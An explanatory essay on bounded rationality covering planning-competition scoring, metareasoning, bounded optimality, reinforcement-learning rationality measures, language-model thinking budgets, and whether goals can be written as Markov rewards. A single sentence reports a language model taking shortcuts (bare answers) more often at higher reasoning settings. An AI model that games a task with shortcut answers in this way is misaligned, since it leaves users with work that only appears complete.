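V-JEPA 2-AC takes 16 seconds to choose each movement of a robot arm, and a racing drone would crash if its controller took even one second. The definition of a rational action doesn't include this time, so a designer who cares about delay has to add it to the score. Planning researchers do this by giving every program the same limits on time and memory. *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that judged both the planners and their plans.

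### Three scores for planners

The competition's classical track had three subtracks. Programs had 30 minutes per task in the optimal and satisficing subtracks and 5 minutes in the agile one, always with 8 GiB of memory. Each task earned a score between 0 and 1:

- In the optimal subtrack, a planner scored 1 for a plan with the lowest possible cost and 0 otherwise.
- In the satisficing subtrack, it scored C*/C, where C is the cost of the cheapest plan it found and C* is the cost of a reference plan.
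- In the agile subtrack, it scored 1 for finding any plan within a second, and 1 − log T / log 300 for finding one in T seconds, up to the limit of 300.

The agile formula gives a score of about 0.60 at 10 seconds and 0.19 at 100. Each doubling of the time lowers the score by 0.12, whether from 2 seconds to 4 or from 100 to 200. The organisers chose a logarithm because tasks get exponentially harder as they grow.

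Suppose the reference plan has a cost of 10. One planner finds a plan of cost 20 within a second and stops. Another finds its first plan after 100 seconds and improves it to a cost of 10 by the 25th minute. The fast planner scores 0.5 for quality and 1 for speed, while the slow one scores 1 for quality and 0.19 for speed.

The results included a reversal of this kind. The table gives total scores over all seven domains.

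| Planner | Plan quality | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu | 71.9 | 35.9 |
| LAMA | 68.8 | 40.3 |
| DecStar | 62.9 | 40.3 |

Scorpion Maidu won the satisficing subtrack, just ahead of Levitron, a close relative that scored 71.8. DecStar won the agile subtrack. In the Rubik's Cube domain alone, Scorpion Maidu led 14.2 to 12.4 on quality, and DecStar led 13.0 to 9.6 on speed. No entrant beat LAMA's speed score, but LAMA could not win because the organisers ran it as a baseline.

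The scores also depended on which features of the planning language a program could handle. In the optimal subtrack, a baseline that searched without any heuristic solved 50 tasks and beat 11 of the 22 entrants. One reason is that half the entrants had little or no support for conditional effects, effects that an action has only in some states. Programs needed this support to solve the Rubik's Cube tasks.

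Many teams divided the time among several algorithms, because an algorithm that works well in one domain often fails in another. Teams described 25 of the 65 classical entries as portfolios of this kind. Ragnarok, which won the optimal subtrack with 77 solved tasks, combined several kinds of search.

A separate learning track also limited how long programs could learn before they received the new tasks. Each program had 24 hours to learn from about 100 easy tasks in a domain, then 30 minutes for each new task. The winner, GOFAI, scored 508.5 out of 900 for plan quality, while LAMA scored 517.6 without any learning. Muninn, which relied on neural networks, scored 226.3, but the organisers ran it without the graphics processors it was designed to use.

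### Rankings under another measure

The Planner Museum, a project that reran old planners on modern machines, scored each planner by the number of tasks it solved. Lequen and colleagues chose this measure because it is the only one that planners from every competition were designed to improve. Levitron came first with 953 tasks. Saarplan, from 2018, solved 926, more than Scorpion Maidu's 895. DecStar solved 801, and Lequen and colleagues explain that it omits landmarks to save computing time and fails to solve some tasks as a result.

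A total score can hide large differences between domains. On Scanalyzer, a domain from 2008, almost no planner solved more than 20 tasks, but System R, from 2000, solved all 30. On a satellite domain from 2002, a planner from the same year solved about twice as many tasks as recent ones, so it might be the better choice for someone scheduling satellites.

The International Planning Competition ran again in 2026, with numeric tracks whose tasks involve quantities such as fuel. The rules for these tracks kept the domains secret until the evaluation so that teams could not tune their planners to the test tasks. They also allowed each team only two configurations per track, which stopped teams from gaining an advantage by entering many versions. The organisers presented the results at a planning conference that summer, according to the Oxford Robotics Institute's *GOALS@ICAPS Recap*.

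### Planners and learners with the same rewards

The 2023 competition also had a probabilistic and reinforcement learning track, which scored programs by reward. Its eight domains included heating buildings, controlling reservoirs, flying drones and recommending products. The organisers' software turned one description of each task into both a simulator for learners and a model for planners. All programs therefore faced the same rewards, but a planner could use the model's equations, while a model-free learner could only try actions and observe the results.

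The organisers released three tasks per domain a week before the deadline and added two more per domain for the evaluation, making 40 in all. Each program had an hour to tune itself and then four minutes for each of 50 trials. Rewards no better than those from acting at random or doing nothing counted as 0. The highest average reward any method achieved counted as 1, with the others scaled in between.

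On this scale, a program's score depends on which other programs enter. Suppose doing nothing earns 20 and two programs earn 60 and 100. The weaker program scores (60 − 20)/(100 − 20) = 0.5. If a third program enters and earns 180, the weaker program's score drops to (60 − 20)/(180 − 20) = 0.25, though it still earns 60. The satisficing subtrack mostly avoided this problem by using reference plans that did not come from the entrants.

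There were 29 registrations, and four teams qualified, three with model-free learners and one with a planner. Only the planning team, DiSProD, made a final submission that the organisers could evaluate. It had the best result on 18 tasks, compared with 15 and 10 for two versions of the organisers' baseline, JaxPlan. When programs tied for best, each was credited with the best result. Both versions of JaxPlan also used the model, one to optimise a sequence of actions and the other to train a policy.

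No learner received a score, so the track doesn't show that planners earn more reward than learners. It does suggest that building a learner to handle such varied tasks within the limits was difficult, though most registrants never reached the final stage, whatever their method. Taitler and colleagues offer two reasons why learners might struggle. Large tasks require much more exploration, and one recommendation task had up to 40,000 possible actions per step. Learners also can't see which parts of a task are independent. If a wall separates two rooms, a planner can tell from the model that heating one won't affect the other, whereas a model-free learner has to find this out by trial. Both explanations are plausible, but the track didn't test them.

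### When to stop thinking

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts how Herbert Simon proposed in 1955 to replace "the global rationality of economic man" with behaviour that real organisms can manage. Economists had long assumed that people choose the best available option, however much effort it takes to find. Simon's best-known alternative is satisficing, in which an agent sets an aspiration level and accepts the first solution that reaches it. Planning competitions use the word more loosely, since a planner in the satisficing subtrack can keep improving its plan until time runs out.

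The aspiration level should depend on how much each second of thinking lowers the score. Suppose a program produces one random plan per second, with a quality equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and loses 0.02 from its score each second.

| Aspiration level | Average number of plans | Average quality accepted | Quality minus time cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
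| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.575 |

The best level is 0.8. If a program already has a plan of that quality, its next attempt has a 0.2 chance of improving on it, by 0.1 on average. The expected gain is therefore 0.02, which equals the amount deducted from the score for the time the attempt takes. If each second reduced the score by only 0.005, the best level would rise to 0.9. Russell and Subramanian (1995) note in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that such calculations are possible for some problems, but object that they leave the rest of the agent's design fixed.

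The same comparison of gain and loss applies to any computation that might change a decision. Its value is the expected result of the action chosen afterwards, minus the expected result of the action preferred now, minus the loss from the delay. Suppose a game program rates move A at 0.5 and move B at 0.4, and a further search would show with equal probability that B is worth 0.7 or 0.1. Half the time the program would switch to B and get 0.7, and otherwise it would stay with A and get 0.5, for an average of 0.6. The search raises the expected result by 0.1, so the program should run it if the loss from the delay is smaller than that. If the search could only show that B is worth 0.35 or 0.45, it would gain nothing, because the program would choose A either way.

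In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Russell and Wefald used this idea to choose which positions a game program should examine next. To keep the calculation short, they valued each step of the search as if it were the last. Their Othello program soundly beat a standard search that used the same evaluation function, while examining significantly fewer positions.

Russell and Wefald also show that this shortcut can fail, because two steps can be useful together when neither is useful alone. Suppose each of two steps raises or lowers the estimate for move B by 0.08, with equal probability. One step can raise it from 0.4 to only 0.48, which is still below A's 0.5, so the program gives the step a value of 0 and stops. Two steps would raise it to 0.56 a quarter of the time, for an average gain of 0.015. If the time used by each step lowers the score by 0.001, the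 program should have continued.

### Four standards of rationality

Russell and Subramanian compare four standards for an agent, which are easiest to see in a chess program playing against a clock.

**Perfect rationality** requires a program to take the action with the highest expected result at every instant, even while it is still computing. No real program can do this in tournament chess.

**Calculative rationality** requires the program to eventually return the move that was right when it started thinking. A program that searches the whole game meets this standard but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time.

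**Metalevel rationality** requires the best combination of computations and move for each decision. But deciding which computations to run also takes time, and can be harder than choosing the move. Russell and Wefald's program saved most of that time by estimating the value of each computation instead of working it out exactly.

**Bounded optimality** applies to the whole program instead of to single moves or computations. For a machine M and a range of situations E, a program l is bounded-optimal if

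V(l, M, E) ≥ V(l′, M, E) for every program l′ that M can run,

where V is the program's expected score. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs. Most of them don't play legal chess, but at least one must have the highest expected score under tournament rules. Some program can therefore always meet this standard, which is its main advantage over perfect rationality.

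The score V is a performance measure, so a bounded-optimal program need not represent V or estimate the value of its own computations. It could be a fixed set of reflexes if no other program that fits on the machine scores higher.

### Sorting mail before the next letter arrives

Russell and Subramanian work out the bounded-optimal program for a machine that reads handwritten postcodes and sends each letter to a bin. A letter scores 1 if it is sorted correctly, 0 if it is misread, and something in between if the machine sends it to a reject bin. The machine can run several recognition procedures, each with its own run time and quality (the probability of reading the postcode correctly). When time runs out, it uses the answer from the best procedure it has completed.

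Suppose the program has three procedures. Procedure A takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2, B takes 5 seconds and has a quality of 0.5, and C takes 7 seconds and has a quality of 0.7.

If the deadline is known, the machine should run the best procedure that finishes in time. With 6 seconds it should run B, and with 8 seconds it should run C. If there is no deadline but each second carries a fixed penalty, it should run the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the total penalty. Each of these procedures gains 0.1 in quality per second, so C is best if the penalty is below 0.1 per second, and none is worth running if it is above that.

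When letters arrive at unpredictable times, it can help to run several procedures in order. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 10 seconds, and a signal announces it just in time for the machine to act. If the machine runs A and then B, it has A's answer after 2 seconds and B's after 7. The letter has a 0.8 chance of arriving after A finishes, so A's quality of 0.2 contributes 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. It has a 0.3 chance of arriving after B finishes, and B improves the quality by 0.3, which adds 0.09 for a total of 0.25. Adding C would gain nothing, since it would finish at 14 seconds.

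C is the most accurate procedure, but running it alone is worth only 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running B alone is worth 0.25, the same as running A and then B. If A had a quality of 0.25, the sequence would be worth 0.275, more than any single procedure.

Russell and Subramanian then simulated a machine with 40 neural networks whose running times ranged from 1 to 40 seconds. A network that ran for t seconds had an accuracy of 1 − e^(−0.9t), or about 59% after one second and 93% after three. They proved that at least one of the best sequences runs its procedures in order of increasing quality, but this still leaves 2⁴⁰ sequences, about a trillion. Dynamic programming avoids checking each one. For every procedure and finishing time, it stores the highest value of any sequence that ends with that procedure at that time, then builds longer sequences from these values. With 40 networks, this takes on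 the order of a million steps.

The machine had its highest score per second when letters arrived every 10 seconds on average. At that rate, the best sequence scored about 7% higher than the best single network on the same hardware. The sequence's advantage grew as arrival times became less regular, because it had a quick answer ready for an early letter and a better one for a late letter.

### The difficulty of finding the best program

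The definition of bounded optimality guarantees that a best program exists but provides no method for finding it. Even for the mail sorter, Russell and Subramanian cite a proof by John Binder that finding the best sequence can take an exponential number of queries if the designer can learn the distribution of deadlines only by querying its value at individual times. They also concede that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve for larger classes of programs.

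One reply is that the designer has to find the program only once, before the machine starts work, whereas a metalevel-rational agent must do extra reasoning at every decision. This is an advantage when the machine will sort millions of letters. The difficulty remains, though, because the designer's time is also limited, and the best program may change if the processor is faster or letters arrive at a different rate.

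Russell and Subramanian therefore propose a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. It allows a program to fall short of the best one, as long as a faster machine would make up the difference. A program l meets the standard if there is a fixed number k such that, in all sufficiently complex situations,

V*(l, kM) ≥ V*(l′, M) for every program l′,

where kM is a machine k times as fast as M and V* is the score in the worst case at that level of complexity. Computer scientists make a similar allowance when they compare algorithms by how fast their run times grow and ignore constant factors.

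This standard lets a designer build a program without knowing the deadline. The program runs the best procedure for a deadline of 1 second, then the best ones for 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. For the three mail procedures, it runs nothing, then A twice, then C. On a machine four times as fast, it has A's answer after 0.5 seconds and C's after 2.75, so it is always at least as far along as the original machine running A and then B.

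Four times the speed is enough in general. Suppose a rival program needs t seconds. The first long-enough deadline in the doubling series is less than 2t, and the earlier attempts together take less than another 2t, so the total is less than 4t. If taking longer lowers the program's score and there is no signal when the deadline arrives, the program also needs to know when to stop. Russell and Subramanian give it an aspiration level, as Simon proposed.

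A factor of four could matter to the owner of a sorting office, who would have to buy the faster machine, though it may not matter to a theorist. The 7% gain from the best sequence required no new hardware. The weaker standard is more useful for ruling out designs that would perform poorly on any affordable computer than for choosing between two good ones.

Learning can also replace part of the design work. Russell and Subramanian prove that if the learned procedure for each run time is within ε of the best possible quality, and the quality estimates are within ε′ of the truth, then with high probability the program scores at most ε + 2ε′ below the best. If ε is 0.02 and ε′ is 0.01, the loss is at most 0.04. The guarantee covers only programs that run such procedures in sequence.

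### How far a learner falls short in deployment

Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measure an agent's mistakes by comparing each action with the best one available. The loss from an action is

Q*(s, a°) − Q*(s, a),

where Q* is the value of taking an action in deployment and acting as well as possible afterwards, a° is the best action and a is the one the agent takes. Adding up the expected losses over a run gives the agent's total shortfall.

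For example, if the parcel robot must avoid the wet square, a delivery takes 8 moves when its first step is up and 10 when its first step is right, because it then has to come back. The step right therefore has a loss of 2 moves, and the step back has a loss of 0. If the robot makes this mistake once in every ten deliveries, its average shortfall is 0.2 moves per delivery.

Designers usually can't calculate the shortfall in deployment because they don't know the true values there. Qian and colleagues instead prove a limit on how much it can differ from the shortfall in training. One part of the limit accounts for changes in the environment, and another for what the agent failed to learn from limited experience. The term for a change in how actions affect the world grows with the square of the length of a run.

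They tested the theory by training DQN, the program that learned Atari games, on two small simulated tasks, driving a taxi and walking beside a cliff. The environment sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one in training, but never in deployment. The gap grew as these replacements became more frequent. A penalty on large network weights, at the best strength they tried, reduced the gap from 35.3 to 15.1 in the taxi task and from 206.7 to 150.1 in the cliff task. The cliff result is clearer, since the taxi figure without the penalty varied widely over only five runs. Two weaker penalties made almost no difference in the cliff task.

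A small gap doesn't show that an agent acts well, because an agent that makes equally bad choices in training and deployment has a gap of 0. Qian and colleagues also allow designers to use the agent's own estimates when the true values are unknown. An agent that always takes the action it rates highest then has no measured loss in training, however bad its ratings are. Russell and Norvig's warning about agents that score themselves applies here, though the theory adds a term for errors in the estimates.

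The measure also leaves out the time an agent takes to decide, so its standard is perfect rationality. An agent may fall short of that standard because its program is poor or because no program could reach it on the same machine. To tell which, a designer would need to know the best score possible on that machine, which brings back the problem of finding the best program.

### Thinking budgets for language models

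Developers limit a language model's thinking by the number of tokens it may write, or by a setting such as "low" or "high". These limits are hard to compare with the limits on other programs. When Corrêa and colleagues tested language models against classical planners, for instance, they limited the planners' time and memory but gave each language model a single attempt.

Tests of language-model agents often combine several limits. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) tests agents on tasks such as planning a trip from a catalogue of options. In its main tests, Gemini 3.6 Flash runs at a low thinking level and can write at most 4,096 tokens per call. Each task allows 50 calls, five submissions and 30 minutes. The agent delivers the first permitted plan that satisfies its written specification, which is satisficing in Simon's sense. The experimenters then score that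 plan by its value to a simulated user, who may accept trade-offs that the original request did not mention. An agent can therefore stop well within its limits with a plan that meets the specification but isn't the one the user would like most.

A larger budget can also help a language model find shortcuts. In the train-sorting tests described earlier, GPT-5 mini answered with a bare list of trains more often at higher reasoning settings.

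*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of how one system used its limited time. The system, based on Nvidia's Nemotron language models, officially took part in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. It had 4.5 hours on each of two days, worked on three problems at a time, and used a program to judge its proofs as it searched. It scored 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for a gold medal, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two.

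The system used about 707 million tokens and 1,464 hours of GPU time to find all six proofs it submitted. It then completed the rounds of search already under way, bringing the totals to 2.31 billion tokens and 4,800 hours. About 70% of the computation therefore added nothing to the score, and progress had levelled off before the deadline.

The extra search could still be rational, because twelve points were available on the two unsolved problems and the competition didn't penalize computing time. If the score had deducted points for each processor-hour, as in the mail sorter's fixed-cost case, the system would have needed to estimate whether another round was likely to produce a better proof. Its judging program could help, because the marks it gave during the search closely followed those of an independent evaluation.

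## Whether every goal can be written as a reward

The mail sorter and the planning competitions reduced each program's results to a single number. Reinforcement learning rests on a broader assumption, that a designer can express any goal through numbers the agent receives at each step. Richard Sutton stated this in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a reward. Taha quotes the hypothesis in full in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*.

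Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make a stronger claim with a similar name in *Reward is enough*. They propose that intelligence and its abilities, such as perception and learning, can be understood as serving to maximise reward. AI researchers have traditionally given each ability its own objective (McGill University lecture slides, *Reward is Enough*). On Silver and colleagues' view, a robot rewarded only for delivering parcels across a busy city would have to learn to see, plan and deal with people to earn its reward.

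Either claim could be true without the other. A reward might express a goal perfectly and still be too sparse for any learner to use. A simple reward might produce a very capable agent even if no reward can express some other goal. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to check its work without being rewarded for checking, which gives the stronger claim a little support, though it started from a pretrained model. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a single number is not enough for general intelligence and that designers need several rewards at once. That dispute is hard to settle by proof, but the reward hypothesis is easier to make precise, and researchers have proved a good deal about it.

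### Three kinds of task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learner, Bob, through a reward. The reward must be Markov, which means that it depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, not on anything earlier. Alice's task can take one of three forms:

- a set of acceptable policies, with every other policy unacceptable;
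- an ordering of policies, which may leave some of them unranked;
- an ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length.

An ordering of policies or trajectories can express more detail than a goal. Suppose a robot has to reach a flag on a grid that also contains a fire. Under the goal "reach the flag", walking into the fire and never leaving the start are equal failures, but an ordering of policies can rank staying at the start above walking into the fire. An ordering of trajectories can also express a fallback, such as reaching the flag within thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point within twenty.

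A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if all of them earn the same expected total reward from the start state and every other policy earns less. It expresses an ordering of policies or trajectories if their totals follow that order. Abel and colleagues prove that each of these three forms includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

In one of their counterexamples, a robot never enters a certain room, but Alice still cares what it would do there. Two policies that differ only in that room produce the same behaviour and so earn the same reward. This counterexample is easy to dismiss because few owners would value that distinction. The other counterexample is a task that somebody might want.

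### Two rooms and two colours

A robot alternates between a left room and a right room, and in each room it shows a red or a blue light, which doesn't affect its movement. Its owner wants the same colour in both rooms and doesn't mind which. There are two states, two actions and four policies. The two policies that show the same colour in both rooms are good, and the two that show different colours are bad.

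Starting on the left, the robot is in the left room at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and in the right room at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. With a discount factor of γ, the value of a policy is

V = [ r(left, colour shown there) + γ r(right, colour shown there) ] / (1 − γ²).

The sum of the two good policies' values includes each of the four possible rewards once: red on the left, blue on the left, red on the right and blue on the right. The sum of the two bad policies' values includes the same four rewards with the same weights, so the two sums are equal whatever rewards the designer chooses. No choice of rewards can therefore make both good policies worth more than both bad ones, because the good policies' sum would then be larger.

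For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot earns 1 for showing red in either room. Showing red in both rooms is worth 10 and showing blue in both is worth 0, while the two mixed policies are worth 5.26 and 4.74. The values in each pair add up to 10. Rewarding red makes one good policy the best of the four and the other the worst.

The same reward does express a slightly different task, in which the owner accepts anything except blue in both rooms, as long as the acceptable policies can have different values. If they must have equal values, no reward can express this task either, because any reward that makes the three acceptable policies equal also gives blue in both rooms the same value. Whether a reward can express a task therefore depends partly on how strictly the designer defines success.

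Abel and colleagues show that the same-colour task still cannot be written as a reward if the designer can also choose the discount factor or change where the actions lead. In a larger version of the task, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. They explain that a reward ties the values of similar policies together, so it cannot make two policies acceptable and the policies that combine their parts unacceptable.

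### Adding memory to the state

The owner can still get matching lights by adding the last colour shown to the state, alongside the room, and giving the robot a reward of 1 whenever it repeats that colour. At γ = 0.9, each good policy earns 0 at the first step and 1 at every later step, for a discounted total of 9. The mixed policies earn 0. A policy that switches colour even once earns less than 9, so the best policies are exactly those that keep to one colour.

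This repair works in the same way as adding the fact "customs visited" to a planning problem. It works for any task that depends on a limited amount of history, but the number of states can grow quickly. Remembering the last ten colours multiplies it by 1,024, and a learner may need experience of most of those states. The designer must also notice that the state is missing something.

Language models trained on checked answers already have much of this memory because their state contains everything written so far, so a reward can depend on a whole answer. But that state doesn't carry over between separate conversations. If a company wants its model to give two customers the same verdict, and doesn't mind which, scoring each conversation separately recreates the problem of the two rooms, so the company has to score the two answers together.

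### Finding a reward where one exists

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that there is none. For each policy, it calculates how often the agent is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. The requirements on the values are therefore linear equations and inequalities in the unknown rewards, which linear programming can solve.

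For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm needs to compare them only with the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. An agent can turn any unacceptable policy into the best one through a series of improvements, each in one state. If the best policy is acceptable, the series must pass through one of the compared policies just before it reaches an acceptable one. Because each step is an improvement, the policy it started from can't be better than that compared policy. So if every compared policy is worse than the acceptable ones, all other unacceptable policies must be worse too.

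The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, but that size includes the designer's list of policies. Ten states with four actions each allow 4¹⁰ policies, or about a million, and few designers could sort through them all. The algorithm also requires an exact model of how actions change the state. A task may have a suitable reward in each of two buildings but no single reward that works in both. If the designer can choose rewards only from a fixed, finite list, finding a suitable one becomes NP-hard.

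Abel and colleagues studied small random environments, most with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Tasks that no reward can express are therefore not limited to contrived puzzles, although random sets of policies may not resemble what people want.

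### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, object to defining a goal by the behaviour it should produce, because such a definition leaves the agent little to work out. They start from preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries that produce different histories with given probabilities. One policy is better than another if, from some point on, the designer always prefers the histories it produces. This removes the fault with the never-entered room, because two policies with identical histories are equally good.

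They prove that a Markov reward expresses such preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who used them in the 1940s to characterise maximising expected utility.

*Completeness* requires that, for every pair of lotteries, a person judges one better or both equally good. Someone who cannot rank a just outcome against a merciful one, but does not consider them equally good, violates this requirement.

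*Transitivity* rules out cycles of preference. An owner who prefers whichever delivery route wins on more criteria can violate it without noticing. Suppose route A ranks first on speed, second on safety and third on price; route B ranks third, first and second; and route C ranks second, third and first. Then B beats A on safety and price, C beats B on speed and price, and A beats C on speed and safety.

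*Continuity* requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. The parcel robot's strict rule, which first maximises the chance of delivery and only then saves moves, violates this. If A is a certain delivery in 4 moves, B a certain delivery in 8 and C a broken parcel, the rule ranks B above any gamble with even a one-in-a-billion risk of C. With no risk of C, the gamble is simply A, which is better than B.

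*Independence* requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, never changes which is better. A limit on an average can violate this. Suppose the parcel robot's owner tolerates a 5% breakage rate and otherwise wants speed. The detour takes 8 moves and breaks nothing, while the straight route takes 4 moves but breaks 10% of parcels, which is over the limit, so the detour is better. If each is then mixed half and half with the detour, the first mixture is still the detour, but the second averages 6 moves and 5% breakage. The second is within the limit and faster, so it is now better.

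Penalizing breakages cannot reproduce this preference, whatever the size of the penalty. If a broken parcel carries the same penalty as 40 moves, the two routes and every mixture of them tie at 8. With any other penalty, one of the pure routes is best. This is a general problem with turning limits on averages into a reward, and Bowling and colleagues use a similar example.

The fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*, concerns time. Let u be the utility that the first four conditions provide, let t be one step of experience, and let t·A mean that step followed by A. The condition amounts to

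u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [ u(A) − u(B) ],

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. Putting the same step in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them, but it can't reverse it. The same-colour task breaks this condition. After a red light the owner prefers red to blue, and after a blue light the owner prefers blue to red.

The reward follows in one line. Let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and call the utility of the single step r(t). The equation becomes

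u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A),

which has the same form as the earlier equation for the value function. The discount factor may differ from step to step, so the theorem covers tasks that end, tasks that discount and tasks that run forever without discounting. Bowling and colleagues have since published a version of the proof in the proof-checking language Lean.

If only the first four conditions hold, a reward still exists, because the designer can define the reward for each step as the change in utility that the step brings. However, this reward may depend on the whole history. Adding the fifth condition makes it possible to use a reward without memory of that history.

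### Whether the excluded preferences are reasonable

A defender of the hypothesis can answer that any preference that violates the five conditions is confused, and that no agent should have such a goal. This is convincing for cyclical preferences, which leave an agent with no best option to aim for. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, give a good argument for independence. In it, a coin decides whether someone gets a fixed prize or a choice between L and M, and the coin has already landed out of sight. If the person gets the fixed prize, their preference between L and M makes no difference, and if they get the choice, they should pick whichever they would prefer without the coin toss.

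People often break the condition nonetheless. In a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a guaranteed million to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The two choices differ only in that both options in the first include an extra 89% chance of one million. Bowling and colleagues reply by distinguishing how people behave from what goals they can rationally express.

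That reply works less well for the 5% limit on broken parcels. The owner may have signed a contract that sets the limit over a whole year, in which case mixing the two routes is a sensible way to meet it. One could treat compliance with the contract as part of the outcome and reward it at the end of the year, but the robot's state would then have to include a running count of breakages.

The fifth condition is harder to defend as a requirement of rationality. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use a closely related condition, that an agent must ignore the past when it compares futures. They find it reasonable when the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future. But an owner who wants the lights to match can predict the robot's movements and still care about the last colour. That preference isn't irrational, and it shows only that the designer chose too small a state.

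A deeper objection to completeness is that some values, such as happiness and justice, may have no common measure. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on this problem. A stick can be longer or heavier than a billiard ball, but it can't be greater without qualification. Similarly, a walk on the beach may be neither better nor worse than breakfast. The two need not be equally good either. Someone who was exactly indifferent between them would prefer the breakfast if it came with slightly better coffee, but many people would still have no preference.

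An agent that faces both options has to act, and a designer can always assign numbers that decide between them. The agent will then treat the numbers as a real ranking and give up any amount of one value for enough of the other, even though nobody held that view. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan ask designers to know which conditions a reward imposes and to stay open to other ways of describing goals, without concluding that designers should abandon rewards.

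*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem but looks to biology for a different kind of goal. A bacterium regulates its acidity and moves towards food within its lifetime, but these activities serve a goal that operates across generations. The paper argues that this open-ended process is goal-directed in a sense the hypothesis was not designed to capture.

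### Other languages for objectives

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of writing an objective. They count one as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ordering of policies that the other can. This ranks the 17 only partially, because in many pairs each can produce an ordering that the other cannot.

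A reward machine is a Markov reward with a small, explicit memory. It has a fixed number of internal states, changes state in response to events, and gives a reward that depends on the change. For the two rooms, its internal state is the last colour shown. Reward machines can express everything that Markov rewards can, and more.

Linear temporal logic adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, and each formula is either true or false of a whole run. The formula "always red, or always blue" expresses the same-colour task directly. The task of returning to rooms 5 and 7 forever becomes "always eventually room 5, and always eventually room 7". The agent maximises the probability that the formula is true.

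Multi-objective methods keep several rewards and combine their totals by some rule. An autonomous taxi, for instance, might have separate rewards for safety, punctuality and energy use. If the rule is a weighted sum, the result is equivalent to a single ordinary reward. Other rules can rank safety strictly first, or require each total to reach a minimum, as in a constrained problem. These rules can express goals that a single reward cannot, because they violate at least one of the five conditions.

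| Language | How it expresses "same colour in both rooms" | Something it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward, discounted | It can't | "Never leave the path", with every policy that might leave it tied |
| Markov reward, averaged over an endless run | It can't | A preference about the first few steps only |
| Reward machine | 1 for repeating the last colour | "Never leave the path", with every policy that might leave it tied |
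| Temporal logic | Always red, or always blue | A strict ranking of three plans with certain outcomes |
| Several rewards, combined after averaging | Penalise any gap between the rooms' shares of red | A preference about a state the agent never reaches |

The path example shows why discounted rewards and temporal logic differ. Suppose a robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving the path at each step. Over an endless run it will certainly leave at some point, so the formula "always on the path" has a probability of 0, and the same is true if the chance is one in a million. The probability is 1 only if the robot has no chance of leaving. With a reward of 1 for each step until the robot first leaves, and γ = 0.99, the expected total is 100 if it never leaves, 99.99 if the chance is one in a million and 91 if it is one in a thousand. A discounted reward can't reproduce the formula's sudden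 drop from 1 to 0, because a tiny change in a policy changes its total only slightly.

Here the reward seems the better choice, even though the formula expresses something the reward can't. No real robot is perfect, and the formula gives no reason to prefer the careful one. "Eventually" has a similar weakness, since it is equally true of a parcel that arrives today and one that arrives in a century. A designer can fix this by adding a deadline.

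Objectives that score a policy by its whole pattern of behaviour are near the top of Subramani and colleagues' ranking. They can express requirements such as "succeed at least half the time, and don't try to do better", which can't be expressed by scoring single runs and averaging the scores. One version of multi-objective learning is as expressive, but only if it can use a separate reward for each combination of state, action and next state. The parcel robot's map has 12 squares and 4 moves, so this would take 12 × 4 × 12 = 576 rewards.

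Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise the most expressive objectives in general, though they did not study how hard each one is to use. They also assume a constant discount factor and policies without memory. The second assumption matters for reward machines, which are most useful when the agent can keep track of the machine's state.

### Preferred observations in place of rewards

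Active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed to explain the brain, does without a separate reward. The designer gives the agent a probability p(o) for each observation o, which is high for observations the agent should bring about. A thermostat might assign a high probability to reading 20 degrees. The agent then chooses the policy with the lowest expected free energy, which has two parts:

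G = E[ −log p(o) ] − expected information gain.

The first part is small if the agent expects to see what it prefers. The second rewards the agent for observations that reduce its uncertainty about the state of the world.

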